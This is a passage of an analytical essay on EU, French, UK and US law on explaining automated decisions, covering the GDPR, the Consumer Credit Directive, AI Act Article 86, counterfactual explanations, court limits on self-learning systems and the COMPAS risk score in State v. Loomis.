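Two newer laws add to the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires EU countries to apply new rules on consumer loans from 20 November 2026. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring systems.

| Provision | Who has the duty | When it applies | What the person can get |
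|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score is decisive | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same company | It relies on a contract or on explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her side, and a way to contest the decision |
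| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Checking her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; she can also give her side and ask for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | A decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

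The directive has a lower threshold than the GDPR. A lender whose staff make the final decision may fall outside Article 22, but Article 18(8) still covers it if the assessment involved automated processing. This makes it harder for lenders to avoid the duty by having a person sign off on the automated result.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, by Łukasz Górski of the University of Warsaw, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring because Article 18(8) does. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but a phone subscription is not usually a loan. If an employee of the operator had considered D&B's score along with other information before refusing the subscription, CK might have had no right to an explanation under either the directive or the GDPR, and Article 86 could have given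 her one. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because its scope is narrow and it overlaps with the GDPR.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act also concern understanding a system's output, but neither entitles the applicant to an explanation. Article 13 requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats these two articles as the middle of three layers of duties, between the technical documentation that providers must prepare under Article 11 and the explanation to the affected person under Article 86.

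### Whether the AI Act's delay covers Article 86

Most of the AI Act's remaining provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

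The delay to December 2027 covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so it applies to Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, in a section on remedies (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The amendment neither changes Article 86 nor sets a separate date for it, so on the text, Article 86 still falls under the general date of 2 August 2026.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, have been postponed, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The obvious reply is that Annex III itself names the uses, and the amendment does not postpone the annex.

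A transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act for high-risk systems that entered service before Chapter III's new date of December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, no private company would have to comply with Article 86 before then, and those that left their systems unchanged would remain exempt afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

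The European Parliament and Council may not have intended this result. Their preamble describes the transitional rule mainly as a way for providers to keep selling an existing design without new certification, and a company can explain a decision without redesigning anything. But the same passage refers to existing systems continuing "without any additional obligations". Until a court decides this, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. The loss is small for borrowers, who have the GDPR and the directive, but it matters more to people whose job applications a recruiter rejects partly on an AI system's advice.

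### Counterfactual explanations

The American loan example used an invented model that subtracts 20 points for high debt, 30 for a short credit history, and another 60 for high debt combined with low income. An applicant with all three problems loses 110 points. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who loses more than 75, which is slightly more lenient than the earlier pass mark.

| Change to her file | Points still lost | Decision |
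|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | Refused |
| Debt no longer high | 30 | Accepted |
| Income no longer low | 50 | Accepted |
| History no longer short | 80 | Refused |

A counterfactual explanation would therefore list less debt or a higher income, but not a longer history. The explanation depends on the lender's limit as well as the model. If the limit were 40 points, only reducing her debt would reverse the decision, but her Shapley values would stay the same.

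When the facts are numbers and there are many of them, software has to search for a suitable change. It usually looks for the smallest one:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x')\le 75$$

Here *x* is her real file, *x*′ is an altered file, and *L* is the number of points that the altered file loses. The function *d* measures the size of the change. Somebody has to choose it, because the model doesn't determine whether paying off €3,000 is a larger change than earning €200 more a month. Sovrano and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on this choice and on which facts the software treats as independent. Older applicants usually have longer credit histories, for example, and a new job may raise income while shortening the applicant's time with her employer.

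The smallest change may also be useless to her. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* gives the example of telling an applicant that the lender would have approved her had she been 50 or younger. Methods for "actionable recourse" consider only changes a person can make, such as cancelling credit cards. This produces better advice, but it would hide that the lender had counted her age against her, which she might need to know to complain of discrimination.

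Even an accurate counterfactual does not show the applicant whether the refusal was wrong. Suppose the lender's past loans show that high debt and low income together justify an extra penalty of only 20 points, and that the model's 60 is a mistake. With the right penalty, she would have lost 70 points and got the loan. Yet she gets the same explanation as she would if the 60-point penalty were correct, namely that less debt or a higher income would have changed the result. Her Shapley values would not reveal the mistake either, since they describe only how the model behaved.

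To show that the penalty was too high, she would need data on how often similar borrowers failed to repay. The lender has that data, but neither Article 15 nor the Court's ruling clearly entitles her to it.

A counterfactual can still reveal some errors. If it mentions her low income and her income is not low, she knows which data to check. If changing only her sex would have reversed the decision, the counterfactual is strong evidence of discrimination. But usually several counterfactuals are true, and the company can send whichever suits it, just as it can choose among attribution methods.

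### How lawyers and researchers rate the methods

State and colleagues showed legal academics and practitioners several kinds of technical explanation for an imaginary bank's automated decision on a credit application. Some explanations gave Shapley values, and others compared the applicant with similar cases that had the opposite outcome. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

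The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. Their view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, and the CJEU based its ruling on the same purpose a month after the study appeared. The study had nine hand-picked participants, so it can't show how lawyers in general would judge these methods. But specialists in AI and law struggled with the explanations, which suggests that ordinary applicants would too.

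Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods with the AI Act instead. They scored ten methods, each of which appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Their formula turns these scores into a compliance score for each relevant article of the Act, based on which properties they think the article requires. Three of the methods illustrate the differences. SHAP is the standard software for Shapley values, DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals, and LIME fits a simple model around one case.

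| Property | SHAP | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that mattered | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Misses no factor that mattered | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the explanation short | 3 | 4 | 3 |

DiCE's low score for stability matters because the CJEU recommended the kind of explanation it produces. The software starts its search at random, so two runs could give the same applicant different advice. This limitation comes from the search, not from counterfactuals themselves. In the loan example, where each of the three facts is either present or absent, a lender could test all eight possible files.

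The scores are a rough guide at best. The researchers asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised each one by reading the literature, without running new experiments. They say the numbers are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top scores apply only to exact calculations, while lenders whose models use many inputs generally have to approximate. None of the seven properties measures whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, which mattered most to the lawyers in the study by State and colleagues.

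### Explanation or justification

Górski proposes a different standard, arguing that refused consumers need a justification based on legal, procedural and social norms. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone came up with an idea, from the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. A chemist may think of a structure in a dream, but other chemists will want evidence for it. Similarly, a judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition but must still give legal reasons. Technical explanations belong to the context of discovery because they describe how the model arrived at its output.

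Górski argues that current practice risks becoming a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally but consumers gain nothing they can use. Companies tell people either too little, such as that a black-box system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights unrelated to their situation. Górski would therefore interpret the right to an explanation broadly, to cover a legal justification as well as a technical account.

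Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides some of the norms. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A justification for the invented applicant would have to show that the lender had kept to such information and had good grounds for the 60-point penalty. In trying to write one, the lender might discover that its records supported a penalty of only 20 points. The proposal's main strength is that it would prompt the lender to check, which neither Shapley values nor counterfactuals would have done.

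The best reply is that a company can write a justification for almost any decision, including one it made for other reasons. Suppose a model marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood. The lender could still defend a particular refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, and the defence might sound reasonable. Only an accurate account of what the model did would reveal the neighbourhood penalty. D&B's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally shows the danger, because it apparently did not match the profile behind the refusal.

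Judges may rely on intuition because they publish their reasons and a higher court can examine whether the law and the evidence support the outcome. Nobody routinely re-examines a refused loan this way, so a justification is much less useful in lending unless the applicant, a regulator or a court can compare it with how the lender made the decision. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" is consistent with this.

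This reply is compatible with Górski's proposal, which keeps the technical explanation and adds to it. It does count against replacing the explanation with a justification, as the slogan "justifiable AI" might suggest. The applicant needs to know what the lender relied on, and then why the lender was entitled to rely on it. Better interpretability methods can help with the first question. Answering the second requires evidence about past loans and a legal argument, even if the lender uses a simple points table.

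### A duty in one firm and the evidence in another

CK dealt with the phone operator, but D&B had calculated the score. European data protection authorities had advised in guidelines, quoted by State and colleagues, that a lender relying on a credit score must be able to explain the score and the reasons behind it. The CJEU was more realistic in the SCHUFA case, observing that the firm receiving the score generally doesn't have the information needed to explain it. The court therefore made the agency that calculated the score answerable whenever the score is decisive.

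The Consumer Credit Directive puts the duty to explain back on the lender. Suppose a bank treats an agency's score as one of several factors. The agency can say that its score was not decisive, so it made no automated decision and owes the applicant no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The bank must explain its assessment, but it knows only the score itself. Both firms could be telling the truth, and the applicant would still not learn why her score was low. She could get a copy of her data from the agency, but not necessarily an account of how the agency used them.

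A bank could prevent this by buying scores only from agencies that supply reasons with them. But a small lender may have little bargaining power over a national credit agency, and neither firm gains much from giving refused applicants better reasons. A legal duty on agencies to give lenders the information they need would be more dependable, and would require no new science if the agency understands its own model.

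The AI Act similarly separates the duty to explain from the evidence. Article 86 makes the deployer explain the decision, but the provider knows how the system works and must write the instructions under Article 13. In CK's case, it isn't obvious whether the deployer would be D&B, which ran the scoring system, or the operator, which acted on the result. If Article 86 already applies to existing systems, deployers have had to explain decisions since August 2026, but under the amended dates their providers don't have to give them instructions for interpreting the output until 16 months later.

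## French and EU rulings that bar self-learning systems from some decisions

American and European credit law lets lenders choose their models, provided that they can explain the results. A deployment limit restricts which models may be used, and the closest existing examples are two court rulings. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, ruled on decisions by public authorities in 2018, and the CJEU ruled on the screening of air passengers in 2022. Both courts excluded systems that can change their own rules without human approval, which is a different property from being too complex to understand.

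### Administrative decisions in France

In 2018 the French parliament adapted national law to the GDPR. One article of the new law let public authorities make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the article, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records their objections to "self-learning" algorithms. They argued that if an algorithm could revise the rules it applied, the authority would not know which rules had produced a decision, would be giving up its power to make rules, and could not publish those rules in advance.

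The Council upheld the article but read it narrowly. An authority may use an algorithm alone only to apply rules and criteria that the authority has defined beforehand. The authority must mention the algorithm in its decision and describe the algorithm's main characteristics to any affected person who asks. If it cannot describe them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. This rules out relying solely on a secret points table, however simple. The algorithm also may not use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, health or political opinions.

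People must be able to appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider its decision without relying only on the algorithm. They can also go to court, where the judge may demand disclosure of the algorithm's characteristics.

The law also required authorities to keep control of the algorithm and its changes, so that they could explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how they had applied it to him or her. Forteza (2018), the member of parliament reporting on the bill, had proposed this wording in *Amendement n° CL237* to clarify what keeping control meant. The Council concluded from this requirement that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

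### Screening air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which checks passengers before they arrive or depart. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, quotes the European Commission's description of these criteria as search terms that pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile. The terms are based on criminal investigations and intelligence, and are meant to find criminals and terrorists the police do not yet know about.

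The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the system, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

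The judges also argued that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Officers have to check every match themselves, and the Court thought that this opacity could make the check pointless. It could also deprive passengers of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially if they wanted to show that a match was discriminatory.

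In one respect this limit is stricter than the French one. The directive already barred authorities from making a seriously harmful decision about a passenger solely because of an automated match, but the Court excluded self-learning systems even from the preliminary step of finding matches. Suppose a program flags a traveller who booked late, paid in cash and has no luggage. An officer who knows these criteria can look for an innocent explanation, such as a funeral. If the program supplies only a name, she must search the whole booking without knowing what to look for, or trust the program. The Court allowed units to pass on a match only if the officer's review produced grounds for reasonable suspicion, and noted that false matches were fairly numerous.

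The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work before she sues, so that she can decide whether suing is worthwhile. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk.

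### The House of Lords proposal

In April 2018, two months before the French decision, the UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a much broader limit. Its report, *AI in the UK*, called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The proposal covered companies as well as public bodies, and applied even when a person made the final decision. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated.

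The government did not take up the proposal. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that transparency was sometimes "prohibitively difficult", as in deep learning. The government wanted to balance transparency against the benefits of AI, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble* notes that it stressed the likely benefits in healthcare. Both sides agreed that some systems could not provide explanations for their decisions, but the government thought that waiting for better systems before using them on important decisions, as the committee wanted, could mean losing too many of those benefits.

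### The argument from effective remedy

The main argument for all three limits is that people must be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and they need the reasons for a decision to do so. By this reasoning, systems that cannot provide reasons should not make such decisions. The Lords committee put more weight on public trust.

People can sometimes win a challenge without knowing the reasons for a decision. Suppose the law grants a rent subsidy to everyone who earns less than €1,500 a month, and an authority's software rejects a tenant who earns €1,300. She can win by producing her payslips, even if nobody finds the software's error. A flagged air passenger has no document that proves she is not a smuggler. She can only challenge the grounds for suspicion, so she has to know them. The argument is therefore strongest for predictions and discretionary judgments, and weaker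 where the law sets conditions that anyone can check.

The tenant still needs some information to decide whether to appeal. The French rules guarantee her a new decision that is not based on the algorithm alone, but only if she asks for one. If she is refused without an explanation, she may assume she earned too much and not ask.

Reasons are also less useful for proving discrimination than the CJEU's wording suggests because, as with refused loans, someone usually has to compare many cases. The Court partly provided for this by giving data protection officers and national regulators access to the criteria. These officers and regulators could make the same comparison for an opaque model by counting its matches.

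It is less clear which systems cannot supply reasons. The Court wrote only that understanding a match "might" be impossible. An authority can still rerun a neural network on altered files and tell the passenger about a change that would have prevented the match. This counterfactual explanation is true but partial. Almost any system could meet a standard that requires only one relevant counterfactual, provided that the authority keeps the version it used, but large neural networks would fail a standard that requires a full account of the calculation. The French requirement of an explanation "in detail" suggests a fuller account, but the Council did not say how much detail was enough.

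An authority could still use a system that cannot supply reasons by letting it approve applications and sending every other case to an official, who would decide afresh and give her own reasons. People whose applications succeed rarely need a remedy. This arrangement would work less well for scarce goods such as university places, where accepting one applicant means refusing another, or if officials came to treat every referral as a probable refusal.

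### A frozen network and a nightly regression

Self-learning and opacity are separate properties. Engineers usually train a neural network, test it and then freeze its weights, after which it no longer learns but is still as hard to understand as before. A simple formula can update itself every night and remain readable.

Suppose a city gives emergency grants to tenants who would probably lose their homes without them. To choose recipients, it could use a neural network that nobody understands but that no longer changes. Or it could use a regression, a formula that weights each fact according to past cases, and have a computer recalculate the weights every night. On Monday the formula gives 20 points for each month of unpaid rent and 5 for each child, and the city pays tenants who score at least 60. A tenant with two months of unpaid rent and four children scores 60. Overnight, new data reduce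 the weight for each child to 4, so an identical family that applies on Tuesday scores 56 and gets no grant.

| Test | Frozen network | Nightly regression |
|---|---|---|
| French bar on algorithms that revise their own rules | Allowed | Excluded, unless the city approves each change |
| French duty to explain in detail | Probably excluded | Allowed, if the city keeps every version |
| EU bar on self-learning systems, if it applied to grants | Allowed | Excluded, unless a person reviews each change |
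| EU concern about opacity | Applies | Hardly applies |
| House of Lords proposal | Excluded until someone can explain it | Allowed |

The bars on self-learning, as worded, exclude a system that modifies itself even if everyone can understand it, but allow a frozen network that nobody can understand. The CJEU's concern about opacity would count against the network, but the Court gave it as a further reason for excluding systems that modify themselves and did not hold that opacity was enough by itself. A frozen network for screening passengers would still have difficulty meeting other requirements in the judgment. The criteria must take account of facts both for and against a passenger, and a judge must be able to examine them. It is doubtful that a judge could usefully examine a million weights.

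Excluding the unsupervised regression is also reasonable, but for a different reason. The city can explain exactly why it refused the family on Tuesday, since each child now counts for 4 points instead of 5. But nobody at the city decided that children should count for less, and nobody checked whether the change was fair or lawful. This is what the French senators meant when they complained that authorities were giving up their power to make rules. Better interpretability methods would not address that complaint, because the formula is already fully interpretable.

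The law should address both defects. The city should have to approve changes to its formula, and it should not use a network to refuse grants if it cannot explain the refusals. The French decision comes closer to this than the EU judgment because it both bars systems from revising themselves and requires authorities to explain decisions. The duty to explain matters more in practice, since an authority can avoid the bar by freezing its model between updates.

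Neither court objected to learning under human supervision. The CJEU required units to review their criteria regularly and to use their experience of false matches to improve them. The city could keep its regression if an official approved each new version. An official who had to do this every night would probably soon stop reading the versions, so monthly updates would make a real check more likely.

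It is less clear whether a unit may use machine learning to find new criteria that officials then approve. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an early commentary, describes the judgment as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. But the Court's wording covers only changes "without human intervention or review", which suggests that a unit could use machine learning to look for patterns in old cases if officials assessed each pattern before using it.

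### Officials also give unreliable reasons

Several witnesses told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that it was unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than people, whose decisions can also seem illogical or impenetrable. An official who refuses a grant may be tired or prejudiced, and may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the refusal. If giving unreliable reasons disqualifies a system, it would seem to disqualify the official too.

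One reply is that courts check whether an official's stated reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, and overturn the decision if not, so they do not need to know how she actually reached it. Górski applies this distinction between discovery and justification to credit in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. This reply defends human decisions, but it also weakens the case against opaque systems, because an official could write a lawful justification for whatever they recommended.

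An expert can test a network for sex discrimination more directly than by questioning an official. If a woman suspects that she was refused because of her sex, the official cannot decide her case again without knowing her sex, but the expert can rerun a frozen network with only the recorded sex changed. This would not reveal every form of discrimination, since other facts may stand in for sex.

The objection therefore succeeds against the Lords committee's demand for a "full and satisfactory explanation", which few human decisions would meet. It is much weaker against the French requirement that an authority set its rules in advance. Officials work under rules that other people wrote and can read, and a manager can correct an official who applies the wrong one. A self-revising algorithm lacks that safeguard unless someone approves its changes.

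### The cost in accuracy

Other witnesses objected that restricting developers to techniques they fully understood would limit what AI could achieve. The committee still wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to have the power to require more transparent AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

Experts from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that passed standardised tests, however they worked internally. Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia, the chip maker, similarly argued that people already rely on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and can break them into pieces and test those. Testing is a good way to find out how often a system is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some groups, but it does not show a passenger whether her own match was an error.

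Giving up an opaque model may not reduce accuracy, since Rudin found that simple models often match complex ones on structured data, but this has to be shown for each task. Even if the opaque model is better at passenger screening, the accuracy that matters is that of the model and the officers together.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose readable criteria flag 600 passengers, of whom 50 are real suspects, while an opaque model flags 500, of whom 60 are. Suppose also that an officer needs ten minutes to check a match when she knows the reason for it and 40 minutes when she does not. In 100 hours, officers could check all 600 matches from the readable criteria and find the 50 suspects. They could check only 150 of the opaque model's matches and, if they took them in random order, would find about 18 suspects. With enough staff, they would find more suspects using the opaque model,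 but a comparison of the two models alone would miss the difference in checking time.

Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the committee that society could accept systems nobody can explain in advance if the benefits are large and money can make up for the harm, but should require transparency where fundamental rights are at risk. Under this test, an opaque system could route parcels but not decide whom the police detain. The test is harder to apply in cases, including much of medicine, where mistakes can do irreparable harm but requiring transparency could mean using a less accurate system that makes more of them.

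### How courts and governments have applied the limits

France's bar on self-revising algorithms leaves large gaps because it applies only when an algorithm alone makes the decision. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains that universities may rank applicants if there are too few places, even for courses open in principle to every school-leaver. Until 2018, an automated system called APB did this. Under its replacement, Parcoursup, university committees assess the applications and may use algorithms to help. The Conseil treated these as human decisions in 2020, so the bar did not apply, but it required universities to publish their criteria after admissions closed and to disclose how far they had used algorithms.

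The CJEU later ruled in SCHUFA that a credit score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, which could narrow this gap. The French article is an exception to the GDPR prohibition at issue in SCHUFA, so a decision may still count as automated if the official making it almost always follows an algorithm's ranking.

In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, the Council reviewed a law that let police and other services test software that detects unusual events in camera footage. The case file from the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) lists the 2018 decision among its precedents on algorithms. The Council upheld the experiment, partly because the law kept the software's development, use and changes under human control. The 2018 bar did not strictly apply, because the software alerted operators and made no decisions about individuals. But the Council again emphasised control over the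 system more than understanding of its calculations.

The EU-level bar on self-learning systems comes from one word in one directive and has not been extended far beyond it. The AI Act permits high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, and lets providers make certain pre-planned changes without a new assessment. In CK's case in 2025, the CJEU required companies to explain automated decisions but did not exclude any type of model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites the passenger judgment for its concern that untraceable reasoning can deprive people of a remedy, which applies equally to models that do not keep learning in use.

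Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued that the judgment left the main problem unsolved because keeping self-learning systems away from the screening rules would not be enough to prevent discrimination by automated profiling. This seems right, since officials can write discriminatory criteria without AI. The judgment prohibits such criteria, including neutrally worded ones that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, but somebody still has to detect them.

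Britain has chosen to require disclosure rather than limit deployment. A minister told Parliament that government departments and their agencies had been required since February 2024 to publish details of their algorithmic tools, including how people oversee them (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). They had published just over 36 records by November 2025, and suppliers could still withhold some commercially sensitive information. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes criticised the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and called for an AI bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026).

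## COMPAS: secret risk scores and simpler alternatives

A French authority may not rely solely on an algorithm it must keep secret, but American judges may consider a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as they have other reasons for the sentence. The best-known score comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS. By 2018 agencies had used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

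### What the score predicts

A COMPAS assessment combines a defendant's criminal file with an interview. It has 137 questions, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime, and of a violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium, and 8 to 10 as high.

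A COMPAS score of 8 means that the defendant's raw score is high compared with other people's, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, quotes an example from the state's corrections department: a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high score for risk of violence even if he has never been violent.

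Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Courts later began to use it for bail and sentencing.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

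Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could dispute them. He could also check the COMPAS report's 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which listed 12 previous arrests. The court thought that group data could contribute to an individual sentence if the judge also weighed other factors, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The two sides disagreed on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed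 that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said the software only compared men with men and women with women.

The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

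- the formula's owner has withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating as populations change
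- its developer intended it for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

These warnings urge caution but give judges no measure of how far off the score might be. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted by the news organisation ProPublica, doubted that judges could follow the instructions in practice, since a high score will make a light sentence much less likely. The court's treatment of Loomis shows how hard it is to prove a breach, because any judge could say afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The sentencing judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. He later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight".

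Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record what they saw as the tool's strengths and weaknesses. She also complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

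### A simple formula that outsiders could not check

COMPAS is probably simple enough for a trained person to follow. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote its documentation, which describes the raw violence score as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=-w_1A-w_2F+w_3V+w_4E+w_5N$$

*A* is the defendant's age and *F* the age at first arrest. The subscales *V*, *E* and *N* summarise answers about past violence, about education and work, and about past failures to comply with supervision. Northpointe did not publish the weights or its method for turning answers into subscales. With both, Loomis's lawyer could have recalculated his score, as a borrower can with a points table.

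Better interpretability methods would not have helped Loomis, because he had only his own scores. Feature attribution requires running the model on altered inputs, and interpretability research requires access to its internals. A court order to disclose the formula, even just to his lawyer and an expert, would have solved most of the problem without new research.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula using data that ProPublica had obtained on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked at people who were on their first arrest and had no known points on any subscale, so only age should have affected their scores. According to the documentation, those scores should have fallen in a straight line with age, but the general score appeared to fall by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 per year until 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. Only the company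 could confirm whether the documentation was wrong or the reconstruction rested on a false assumption.

They also found that the scores did not seem to depend strongly on criminal history. When the Wisconsin court reassured Loomis that he could check the answers about his record, it relied on Northpointe's guide, which said the scores were based largely on criminal history. If the Florida finding also holds in Wisconsin, those answers mattered less than the court assumed.

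Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. If staff enter 1% of answers incorrectly and the errors are independent, about three-quarters of assessments with 137 answers will contain at least one error. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and suspects that many judges do not know that the score leaves it out. A published formula would make the omission obvious.

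### Tests against simple predictors

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether the 137 questions improved predictions. They showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward data, with seven facts about each, including age, sex and criminal history. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after each answer whether it was right. The participants' pooled answers were right in 67% of cases, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

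None of these figures is impressive. About 48% of the defendants were rearrested within two years, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 52% of the time.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung et al., 2020) repeated the experiment and got similar results on the same data. It also tested harder conditions, with 645 participants across all its experiments. When only 11% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time if they got the correct answer after each case, and 60% without that feedback, which is closer to a judge's situation.

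This undermines the claim that untrained people predict as well as software, but not the case for simple models. Lin and colleagues built a standard regression that did at least as well as COMPAS on both outcomes. They also tested it against the LSI-R, another commercial questionnaire, on data from a southwestern state. The half of offenders whom the regression rated riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 58% for participants who had the same information as the regression.

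Accuracy can mislead. Because 89% of defendants were not arrested for a violent crime, a model could match COMPAS's accuracy by predicting that nobody would be. How well a model ranks people by risk is more informative here.

### Three rules and a defendant

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

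$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

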